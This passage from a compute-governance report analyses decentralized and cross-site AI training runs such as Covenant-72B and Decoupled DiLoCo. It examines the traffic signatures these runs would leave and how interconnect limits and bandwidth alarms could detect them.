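Covenant's timing, on the other hand, was unusually regular. The organizers fixed the computing phase at 20 minutes for everyone, so faster chips did not shorten the cycle. Assuming the average number of contributors throughout, the whole run took about 5,500 rounds. A monitor's one-day record would have contained 68 repetitions of the cycle.

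Volume is still informative if the monitor knows how many chips are behind the link. The estimate of about 1 MB/s for inference is for a rack of 72 chips, or 0.11 MB/s for eight. A Covenant worker with eight chips sent about 14 times that and received about 260 times as much. A monitor who assumed the link served a full rack would not find the uploads unusual, but the downloads would still stand out. Training data adds little to this traffic, because each worker processed 11.8 million tokens per round, which is less than 50 MB even at four bytes per token.

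### The running example

Covenant-72B is almost the same size as the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example. The table applies each run's settings to that model, with 20 workers and 10-second steps.

| Method | Time between exchanges | Average sent | Average received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 seconds | 26.6 GB/s | 26.6 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 500, 16-bit | 83 minutes | 53 MB/s | 53 MB/s |
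| INTELLECT-1 settings (H = 100, 8-bit) | 17 minutes | 133 MB/s | 133 MB/s |
| Covenant-72B settings (H = 30, SparseLoCo) | 5 minutes | 6.4 MB/s | 121 MB/s |

With 20 workers, Covenant's settings cut uploads by a factor of 21 compared with INTELLECT-1's but leave downloads nearly unchanged, because SparseLoCo, like DeMo, relies on an all-gather. With more than 22 workers, Covenant's settings would produce more download traffic than INTELLECT-1's.

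The rates in the last row are also four times those of the real Covenant-72B run, where each step took 40 seconds instead of 10 because each worker had only eight chips. The size of a message depends on the model, while the time between messages depends on how fast the worker computes. A small site therefore produces less traffic per hour than a large one training the same model, which gives a monitor less to measure at each small site.

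### Other runs in 2026

Covenant-72B still appears to have used more computation than any other pre-training run completed over the public internet, although several later projects involve more parameters or more participants.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The run used 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer hardware on ordinary internet connections, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. It needed about a twentieth of Covenant's computation but had many times more participants.

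This was possible because no machine held the whole model. Agora splits it into seven pipeline stages, each with many machines, and compresses the activations passing between stages by a factor of about 100. Machines in the same stage occasionally average a small share of their parameters in the background. The system processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of available computing power, 63% of what an ordinary H100 cluster achieved. Its loss stayed close to that of a reference run on machines in one place.

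The traffic signature differs from that of INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B. Activations and their gradients must cross the internet for every small portion of a batch, so a monitor would see a continuous exchange of small messages, without 20-minute silences. Each machine's partners would change as the software routes work around slow or missing machines.

Other projects have trained models with more than 72 billion parameters without completing a run. Macrocosmos, another company on the Bittensor network, split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages on 48 single-chip machines in five US data centers. *Orion-100B* reports training at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent cluster. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total, and describes the test as a demonstration of viability. 0G, a blockchain company, likewise presents its 2025 work on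 a 107-billion-parameter model as a demonstration of a training framework. *Bittensor This Week* reports a test of a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes an ambition to train a trillion-parameter model on the part of Bittensor that produced Covenant-72B. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, that part of the network has since released a 10-billion-parameter model, which came from a competition to improve a shared model.

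### Growth and the distance to the frontier

Researchers compare training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP for INTELLECT-1 and 4.8 × 10^23 for Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralized training projects grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20-fold per year. The largest training runs of any kind grew 5-fold per year. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts they can find enough chips to do so this decade.

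Recent growth has been slower than that trend. Covenant-72B came nearly 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used about eight times as much computation, or roughly 5-fold growth per year. That is no faster than growth at the frontier, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put at 5-fold per year in November 2026. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one large project could change it, but the gap with the frontier has not obviously been closing.

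The size of the gap depends on the comparison. Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B used.

Capable models may need less compute, however. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Covenant-72B's training compute was about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

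backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on tracking computation. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Even so, a monitor should not treat the thousandfold gap to Grok 4 as the distance to a dangerous model, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability.

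INTELLECT-1 is also far less capable than the best models. Epoch AI estimated that it would score about 98 on Epoch's capabilities index. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so the difference represents several years of progress, assuming the scale has stayed the same.

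Epoch AI also estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. The gap may be larger. With the published settings, 20 workers process 236 million tokens in each 20-minute phase, which requires only about 8.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that speed, the network would be about 3,500 times slower than the data center.

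### From 20 workers to thousands

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B show that internet links are fast enough to train models with tens of billions of parameters. A worker training a 72-billion-parameter model can spend 94.5% of its time computing while uploading an average of 1.6 MB/s. Any rule that assumes such training needs a data center's internal network is out of date.

The two runs don't establish that the same method works with many more workers. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a network of Covenant-style workers would need about 2,900 of them, with a total of 23,000 B200 chips. If each worker had to download a 2 GB message from each of the others, it would receive 5.7 TB per round, an average of 4.5 GB/s. Every site would therefore need 36 gigabits per second, far more than the links in either run could carry. A model worth training at that scale would probably also have more than 72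 billion parameters.

Developers could change how the messages travel, for example by having servers average them first, but this would concentrate traffic at the servers. They could also use fewer, larger workers, but this would require 20 data centers with over a thousand chips each, rather than many volunteers. Cruz similarly argues that few people could join Covenant-72B, because its smallest permitted worker cost about $50 an hour to rent.

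Quality is another constraint. Epoch AI estimates from the DiLoCo scaling laws that going from one worker to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the computation by a third. It also estimates that, if the same trend held up to 10,000 workers, a developer would need about six times as much computation as in ordinary training to reach the same quality. No one has tested DiLoCo with anywhere near that many workers.

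Neither run tested whether a monitor could detect it. Prime Intellect showed INTELLECT-1's progress on a public dashboard and thanked its contributors by name, and Covenant-72B's workers registered on a public blockchain. Outsiders can calculate the runs' traffic only because the organizers published their settings, and no one has published a record of the traffic an observer would have seen on the network links.

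Epoch AI expects the companies with the most computing power to avoid the public internet, since they can afford to build more efficient data centers. Some of them study low-communication training anyway. Epoch AI says they do so because it helps them reuse older chips and keep a run going when hardware fails.

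## Decoupled DiLoCo: asynchronous training across company data centers

Companies that own hundreds of thousands of chips always have some that are failing, a problem small networks rarely face. In April 2026, Google published *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which describes a version of DiLoCo designed for this problem. Its workers never wait for each other, so a failure in one doesn't stop the rest. The method also keeps Streaming DiLoCo's low traffic between sites, though that was not its main purpose.

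In ordinary training, all chips must finish a step before any can start the next. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Developers use elastic training, which drops the failed group of chips and continues with the others, but the whole cluster still has to stop while the software rearranges the work.

### One round without a common pause

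Decoupled DiLoCo adds a synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared version of the model. Google's researchers divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at every step, so each fragment had a synchronization interval of 24 steps. A round works as follows:

1. Each worker trains continuously. After every inner step, it sends the synchronizer a short status message that includes how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update of each fragment.
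2. The synchronizer waits for a minimum number of workers to report. This number is the quorum, and in most of the experiments it was one.
3. The synchronizer waits slightly longer, for a period called the grace window, so that slower workers can take part.
4. It collects the current fragment from every worker that has reported and compares each copy with the shared version to get the pseudo-gradients.
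5. It averages the pseudo-gradients, giving more weight to workers that have processed more tokens, and applies the outer optimizer.
6. It sends the new fragment to all workers, which replace their own copies when it arrives. They keep training throughout.

An exchange has to fit within two training steps, which limits the grace window to part of the time left over:

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to exchange the fragment)

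With 10-second steps, a quorum after 1 second and a 5-second exchange, the spare time is 14 seconds. The researchers also capped the window at about one step.

Each worker's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose a healthy worker has taken 24 steps of 1 million tokens each. A worker that took only 12 such steps gets half as much weight. A worker that took all 24 steps with half its chips missing, and therefore half the tokens per step, gets a quarter as much.

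The grace window was essential. In one test, eight workers used two kinds of Google chips, and the slowest worker was 18% behind the fastest before the researchers added further variation. The table shows goodput (the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training) and average scores on text and image tests for a model with 2 billion parameters.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
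|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 workers | Off | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 worker | Off | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 worker | On | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the window, the synchronizer usually updated the model using a single worker's results, and quality collapsed. With it, the chips stayed busy and quality was about the same as when all the workers waited.

### Simulated bandwidth and failures

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, gives the most widely visible figures. In simulations of training across eight data centers, ordinary training needs 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84. In simulations with heavy hardware failures, goodput is 27% for ordinary training and 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo.

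The bandwidth figures are for keeping the chips computing 95% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps. The lower figure also assumes four-bit numbers. At 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second, so the new schedule reduces the requirement by a factor of 60 and quantization reduces it by another factor of 4. With five-second steps, ordinary training needs 40 gigabits per second and four-bit Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.17.

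The researchers simulated failures at a rate of one per chip per year, which they call aggressive. The results depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

| Simulated goodput | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Ordinary training, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers | 98% | 88% | 80% |
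| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 workers | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The 27% in the announcement is for training without elasticity. Decoupled DiLoCo improves on elastic training, which Google already uses, from 58% to 88% at 1.2 million chips, but by only ten percentage points at 150,000 chips.

### Trained models and long-distance runs

To measure model quality, Google trained real models and removed chips from the runs on simulated failure schedules. Douillard reports that models from Google's Gemma 4 family averaged 64.1% on benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with ordinary training. These averages closely match the paper's results for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

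Other comparisons are slightly less favorable. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size in the benchmark tests, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on text against 67.8 for ordinary training, but 55.3 on images against 56.2. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on less data was two points behind on images.

The researchers gave their 5-billion-parameter models the same brief post-training to check for the collapse after fine-tuning seen in the nanochat experiment. Without simulated failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6 on a harder knowledge test and 35.4 on school mathematics, while the ordinary model scored 21.4 and 23.8. There was no general collapse, but "equal quality" is a loose description when the scores differ this much in both directions.

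Google also tested the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight workers in four US regions: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the links between the regions provided 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight workers in one data center, because each exchange finished within one training step.

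Douillard also reports that this run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning ordinary training across regions would reserve much more bandwidth. A 16-bit gradient for this model is 24 GB, so in a ring all-reduce among eight workers, each would send 42 GB per step, which takes over a minute even at 5 gigabits per second. The test shows that Decoupled DiLoCo works on modest links, but its speed advantage would be much smaller over conventional training with enough bandwidth.

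In November 2026, the company Core Automation reportedly trained a model of about 32 billion parameters at two sites some 9,000 miles apart, over a 25-gigabit-per-second link. Light in optical fiber takes about 72 milliseconds to cover that distance, which is a minor delay when training steps last seconds. The link's capacity is a tighter constraint, because one 16-bit gradient for such a model is 64 GB and would take 20 seconds to send. Ordinary synchronization at every step would therefore leave the chips idle most of the time unless the steps were very long. The link can carry at most 270 TB a day in each direction, but the run's actual traffic depends on the synchronization interval and the precision of the numbers sent.

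### The signature of asynchronous training

In the running example, a 70-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps, each fragment is 5.8 GB at 16 bits or 1.5 GB at four. A worker that sends one copy of a fragment per step averages 583 MB/s at 16 bits or 146 MB/s at four. Even the lower rate is about four times the average for Streaming DiLoCo at H = 100, and about 150 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for a rack doing inference. A monitor who only counts bytes would therefore find Decoupled DiLoCo easier to detect than Streaming DiLoCo.

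Using fewer bits would not easily close that gap. In Google's test on a 2-billion-parameter model, reducing precision from 16 bits to four raised loss by 0.09%, while two bits raised it by 32% and one bit by 83%. SparseLoCo can use two bits because it has error feedback, which Google's version does not.

Google's researchers wanted to send a fragment of similar size at every step, so they assigned individual tables of parameters to fragments by size instead of keeping whole layers together. One fragment remained much larger than the others because it holds the table that converts tokens into numbers. In the running example, a monitor could therefore see a message about every 10 seconds and an unusually large one about every 240 seconds, and could infer the synchronization interval from the large ones.

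Timing is less regular than in Streaming DiLoCo. Workers do not pause together, and a worker 18% slower than the rest falls a full step behind every five or six steps. It may miss a round, leaving a gap in its traffic. Failures and changes in speed also shift the synchronizer's pace. Averaging a day's record over a fixed period, as is done for Streaming DiLoCo, would therefore blur the bursts.

The workers' downloads are better coordinated than their uploads because the synchronizer sends the same fragment to every connected worker in each round. A monitor with instruments at several sites could look for messages of the same size that arrive at almost the same time, even if the workers' own steps are out of phase. The small status messages follow each worker's own pace and could reveal its step time, although other traffic would hide them more easily than the fragments.

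Where the traffic goes depends on where the synchronizer runs. It is a single program in the algorithm, but Google splits it into as many parts as there are workers. If all the parts are in one data center, that site exchanges data with every worker and becomes an obvious hub. With eight workers sending four-bit numbers, the hub in the running example would receive and send about 1.2 GB/s. If each part is in the same data center as its worker, most worker-to-synchronizer traffic stays within a site, and the parts exchange fragments over the long links. Google's bandwidth simulation assumes a ring among the data centers, which fits this second layout and has no hub.

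Recovery from failures produces the largest transfers. A worker that has been offline for a long time copies the current parameters and optimizer state directly from a healthy worker, about three numbers per parameter. In the running example, that is 420 GB at two bytes per number, nearly all in one direction. The system allows at most 24 steps for this, so the transfer must average at least 1.75 GB/s, 12 times the regular four-bit traffic. A monitor who saw only this transfer might mistake it for the delivery of a finished model, but it would be three times as large, and the receiving site would join the regular exchanges just afterward.

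Operators can also add workers when chips become available. Google simulated a day-night cycle in which up to 12 temporary workers joined four permanent ones. With all 12, training took 38% less time than with the permanent workers alone, compared with 20% less for ordinary training. A site in such a run could send no training traffic for half the day, so a monitor would need records from several days to recognize the site's part in the daily pattern.

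### Why companies still build fast links

Companies are building very fast links between data centers, although modest ones can support training across regions. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect clusters too large for one site. Deaton, a vice president at the US research and education network operator Internet2, describes a new 57.6-terabit-per-second link between two data centers 300 km apart. The link uses a single pair of optical fibers and is the first phase of a planned AI research network with five US sites, 3,400 km of connections and over 138 terabits per second of total capacity.

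The table shows how long one 140 GB gradient from the running example would take on each link, ignoring the travel time of light.

| Link | Capacity | Time to send 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 12-billion-parameter run | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | 4 to 9 minutes |
| Core Automation's run | 25 gigabits per second | 45 seconds |
| Internet2's first phase | 57.6 terabits per second | 0.02 seconds |

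On Internet2's link, a developer could synchronize the model at every step with almost no delay and would have no need for DiLoCo.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assesses whether this approach could scale to a 10-gigawatt training run, more power than the largest US power plant can supply. The design places data centers near 23 existing gas plants and connects them with 4,800 km of fiber. The data centers would train a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of which are active for each token.

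Each step takes about 5 seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for synchronization, so that training takes at most 5% longer than at a single site. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cross the network. The gradients total 144 TB at two bytes per parameter, so neighboring sites need a connection of 6 petabits per second, about a hundred times faster than Internet2's link. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $410 million, of which $290 million is for installing fiber and $120 million is for switches. This would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers, excluding chips.

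Saving bandwidth is therefore a weak reason for a rich developer to change the training method. Fast links also let engineers keep the training methods they already trust. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings since Llama 4. The paper considers only methods that don't affect the training result, to avoid complicating the work of the teams who tune and debug the models. DiLoCo changes how the model learns, and Decoupled DiLoCo adds another complication because network delays and failures affect which workers contribute to each update. Google's researchers had to record every such event to be able to repeat a run exactly.

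A fast link also gives developers more freedom to divide the model between sites. Meta normally uses data parallelism between buildings, so the traffic between them consists of gradients and parameters. In its tests with a 17-billion-parameter dense model, data parallelism was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism when the connection between clusters had a sixteenth of the bandwidth available inside them. For a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster on the same kind of connection, because adding experts makes the gradients larger but leaves the activations the same size.

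Someone monitoring traffic between company sites therefore cannot assume that all training traffic is gradient exchanges. In a pipeline, activations and their gradients may cross between sites hundreds of times per step, producing many small bursts instead of one large one. The volume also depends on the amount of text in each batch, so the traffic formula based on model size does not apply.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because using several sites requires more permits, adds points of failure and complicates the software. But it expects them to spread training across sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts if a single location cannot supply enough electricity.

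### What fast links leave visible

Much of this infrastructure is hard to overlook. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes multi-gigawatt data centers as easy to track. It also cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, that Microsoft alone had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. Before any data crosses the link, a monitor can use contracts, construction and the fiber's endpoints to identify which sites could train a model together.

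Monitors on the link would record the regular bursts of traffic typical of ordinary training. In Epoch AI's design, each connection would be full for about 0.2 seconds in every 5. Meta reports that 11.3% of all its training traffic crosses between buildings, so a monitor on those links would miss most of the traffic but still have a large amount to measure.

The share of a link's capacity in use can be misleading, however. Ordinary training in the running example sends an average of 14 GB/s, which is only 0.2% of the capacity of Internet2's 57.6-terabit link. A monitor who saw only a utilization chart, and not the number of bytes sent, might think the link was almost idle.

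Dedicated links also move the traffic out of reach of observers on the public internet. Internet2 runs its new AI network separately from the one that serves universities. Smaller customers can now rent similar connections. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 km apart over 12 strands of dedicated fiber and presents them to customers as one cluster. Monitoring such a link requires its operator's cooperation and, if several customers share the link, a way to separate their traffic.

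A company with a fast link may still choose Decoupled DiLoCo over ordinary training, because the method's benefits in a cluster with frequent failures don't depend on bandwidth being scarce. The company could install a 57.6-terabit connection, adopt Decoupled DiLoCo to keep its chips working, and send a hundredth as much data as a monitor expected, without intending to hide the run.

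## A 2026 test of detecting DiLoCo by traffic volume

A monitor could require a cap on data flow between groups of chips instead of working out what a fast link carries. This cap, called an interconnect limit, is set high enough for inference but too low for ordinary large-scale training, which needs far more communication. The idea is slightly older than DiLoCo. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested an interconnect limit against DiLoCo on real chips, and their alarms detected the training run.

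### From export rules to the Fixed Set

The US export controls of October 2022 used a chip's connection speed as one test for restricting it. The October 2023 revision dropped that test, according to the National Law Review. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that officials had overrated connection speed as a chokepoint, partly because manufacturers could sell chips with adjustable speeds.

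In the revision (Federal Register, 2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, also asked for comments on a different way to use connection speed. It described products containing a closed set of chips, for example up to 256, that could communicate quickly with each other. The set as a whole could exchange no more than 1 GB/s with the outside world in at least one direction. The chips would use cryptographic signatures to recognize the other members of their set. The bureau suggested exempting such products from the controls because a buyer could use them to train small or medium models but not very large ones.

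An executive order from the same month was based on a similar assumption. It required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

Kulp and colleagues developed the closed set into a proposal in 2024 and named it the Fixed Set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares it with an adjustable cap, under which each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and accepts only a permitted number, which a regulator could later raise or lower. The Fixed Set is simpler but harder to maintain, because chips in large clusters often fail and someone has to replace them without breaking the seal on the set.

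A cap of 1 GB/s would have worked well against the training methods of 2023. In the running example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps, each 140 GB gradient exchange would take 140 seconds, making ordinary training about 15 times slower. DiLoCo with H = 500 would lose less than 3% of its time under the same cap.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reflects this problem, expecting some short-term benefit from fixed sets but calling their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable". Ansari considers limits built into chips speculative and limits imposed through outside equipment feasible in the near term. Ansari also notes that the literature has no quantitative analysis of which threshold would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate high-performance computing. One rough attempt had been made, but it considered only AI inference as the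 legitimate use.

### A cap of one megabit per second

Scher and Thiergart accounted for low-communication training in their calculation. They started with their estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, which were 131 GB/s for training and 85 KB/s for inference on a group of 128 chips. They then assumed, based on existing methods, that exchanges could be 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. This would reduce training traffic to 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or an average of 13.1 MB/s.

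The assumption about frequency came from DiLoCo experiments, and the one about size came from a compression method tested on fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying the two factors is imprecise. The combined factor of 10,000 was still fairly cautious. The settings Covenant-72B used in 2026 cut uploads by a factor of about 2,200.

They suggested a cap of 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) in each direction to slow even this hypothetical run by a factor of about 100. The 8.12 GB exchange would then take 18 hours instead of about 10 minutes.

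The cap also has to stop pipeline parallelism, in which groups of chips pass activations to each other instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart imagined a model spread over 128 groups, with 5,000 two-byte numbers representing each token between layers. At 125 KB/s, each group could send 12.5 tokens per second to the next. Compressing the activations by a factor of 100, which Agora later achieved, would raise that to 1,250 tokens per second. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens would take about 25 years.

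The proposal is weakest on inference. The cap is only 1.5 times the estimated need of 85 KB/s, and hardware has improved since that estimate. In 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated that a rack of 72 chips would need 1.4 MB/s, 11 times the cap. Compression could close this gap. Scher and Thiergart expect that software could store text tokens in less than one bit each, and at one bit per token the same rack would need about 90 KB/s.

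Loading a model is harder under the cap. At 125 KB/s, copying Llama 3.1 405B onto the chips would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that occasionally gives each group a fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. They present all these numbers as an illustration, and setting real limits would require information that AI companies keep private.

### Four chips and three kinds of work

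Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Each had two Nvidia A100 chips with 80 GB of memory, and a 100-gigabit-per-second (12.5 GB/s) link connected them. A small program on each machine counted the bytes and packets the machine sent and received, and a database collected the counts every 15 seconds.

They ran three kinds of work:

- **Ordinary training.** They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and a smaller mixture-of-experts model on web text. Each chip stored only part of the model and fetched the rest when needed, so parameters as well as gradients crossed the link.
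- **Inference.** One model answered text questions, another generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a third generated five-second videos.
- **DiLoCo.** Each machine acted as one worker and trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B, with H = 500. Between synchronizations, all training traffic stayed inside the machines.

The table shows the traffic between the two machines, leaving out the initial loading of models.

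| Work | Rate | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s | Continuous at this sampling rate |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | Spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s | No traffic between spikes |
| Image generation | Up to about 700 KB/s | Bursts as images are finished |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s | Bursts with longer gaps |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s | Low, with brief spikes |

DiLoCo reduced the total data sent between the machines about a hundredfold, from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Synchronizing every 500 steps should have reduced it at least 500-fold if both runs had the same number of steps, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not explain the difference. Their version of DiLoCo may have sent more data than necessary, in which case a better implementation would leave less traffic for a monitor to measure.

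The runs also appear to have been short. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run would have sent its 10 TB in about 83 minutes. If the DiLoCo spikes are five-minute averages, like the other rates in the study, each spike represents 45 to 60 GB, so the 100 GB total would cover only about two of them. The true peaks would also have been higher than these averages. The test is therefore good evidence of the size of DiLoCo's bursts, but it provides very little evidence about whether a monitor could recognize their rhythm.

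### Why both alarms worked

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose two alarms. One goes off when traffic between machines exceeds 1 MB/s, and the other when it exceeds 2 GB within an hour.

DiLoCo's spikes were 150 to 200 times the first threshold. The second threshold works because DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent but not smaller. A pseudo-gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a single exchange is eight times the hourly allowance. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example, an exchange would be 70 times the allowance.

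The hourly alarm also includes traffic that the first one can miss. The monitor reads the traffic rate only every 15 seconds, but the network hardware counts every byte. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore consider volume-based alarms much more reliable.

The threshold of 1 MB/s could also be a hard cap instead of an alarm, which would make the sampling interval irrelevant. In the running example, sending one 140 GB pseudo-gradient would take 39 hours. DiLoCo with H = 500 would then run almost 30 times slower, so a 100-day run would take about eight years. That slowdown is less than the hundredfold one Scher and Thiergart wanted, but probably enough to make the run pointless.

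### False alarms

Honest inference stayed below the 1 MB/s limit in every test, but the margin was sometimes small. Image generation reached 700 KB/s, or 70% of the limit, with only one request every two seconds. A machine that sustained that rate for an hour would send 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alarm.

The gap is also smaller on realistic hardware. Text inference in the test used about a hundredth of the permitted rate, but the machines had two chips each and handled few requests. A fully loaded rack running only text inference would set off both alarms. At 1.4 MB/s, it would exceed the first threshold and send about 5 GB per hour, two and a half times the second.

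A monitor can set higher thresholds for larger groups of chips, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect the two sides to negotiate them. They suggest a default between 1 and 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s), which an owner could raise by showing a need for more. Even a limit of 10 MB/s would be only about a third of DiLoCo's 28 MB/s average in the running example, though no longer a hundred times lower. Raising the limit to allow more honest traffic also allows some training traffic.

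For images and video, Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most groups of chips to text and watching the others more closely. Another option is to limit only what leaves a group, so a model could take in large images but produce only text. Either would make some useful services more expensive or impossible on monitored chips.

Loading a model set off the alarm during the test because it moves as much data as one DiLoCo exchange, so a monitor can't tell the two apart by volume. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list three possible solutions: measuring total traffic over longer periods, making exceptions for rare bursts, and sending each model through a server that the monitor trusts.

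An exception based only on rarity would work poorly against DiLoCo, because its exchanges are also rare. The trusted server is a better solution because someone checks that the incoming file is a permitted model. A fast connection that opened only for incoming data would also help, because it would let an owner load a model without letting the chips send out pseudo-gradients.

### How much the test proves

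The result supports the fairly narrow claim that a simple threshold can distinguish basic DiLoCo from light inference on a small cluster when the measurements are honest. Extending that claim to a treaty requires several more steps.

The first concerns the cluster. All the models in the test fit on one or two chips or within one machine, so the boundary between machines was also the boundary between copies of the model. Production systems often spread one copy over many machines, which exchange a lot of data even during inference. A monitor would have to draw the boundary around the whole copy, which requires knowing how the site is wired and checking that no other connections exist. The prototype monitored only the main network card and the connection between chips inside each machine.

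Sarbakysh and Moskvin also chose their thresholds largely by looking at charts of the same runs they then used to demonstrate the alarms. This hardly affects the DiLoCo result, because the differences were a factor of 150 or more, but it means no one knows the rate of false alarms. They did not test recorded traffic from a working data center, research experiments, or scientific uses of AI chips such as weather simulation.

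Catching one version of DiLoCo also doesn't show that the same thresholds would catch the others. In the running example, Streaming DiLoCo with H = 100 averages 35 MB/s, about 125 GB per hour, so the hourly alarm should still go off even though each message is only 1.4 GB. In the Covenant-72B run, each worker uploaded an average of just 1.6 MB/s, or less than 6 GB per hour, while downloading 29 MB/s. A monitor would have almost no margin for detecting that run if it counted only uploads, but a wide one if it counted traffic in both directions.

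*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* combines DiLoCo's long intervals with momentum compression and reports sending up to 16 times less data than basic DiLoCo. In the running example at H = 500, that reduction would lower average traffic to 1.75 MB/s, about the same as a busy inference rack. It is unknown whether the method would work at that size. If it did, a monitor could no longer distinguish training from inference by volume alone and would also have to use timing and direction.

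The most serious limitation is that the measuring software runs on the monitored party's own machines, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the prototype "trivially spoofable". A company could use it to demonstrate good behavior voluntarily, but a rival government would have no reason to trust the numbers. They describe stronger versions in which secure hardware verifies the software, and they cite a parallel prototype by Amodo that limits bandwidth with data processing units, separate processors that handle a machine's network traffic. Scher and Thiergart would add inspections, cameras and radio shielding around each group of chips. They think a bandwidth limit of this kind could be ready in less than two years.

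A monitor could also combine network data with measurements of power consumption, memory activity and processor use. Ansari cites classifiers that use all of these to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That figure also comes from a cooperative setting, and no one has systematically tested such classifiers against an owner who is trying to evade detection.

### Reinforcement learning

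The estimates behind interconnect limits are for pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text and nearly all the computation goes into calculating gradients. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, software scores its answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, and it can take much more computation than updating the model.

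*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run that split this work over the internet. Inference workers generated solutions with the current version of the model, and validators checked that they had done so. Training workers used the approved solutions to update the model, then broadcast the new version while generation and training continued. The inference workers did not have to wait for it, so *INTELLECT-2* reports no communication overhead.

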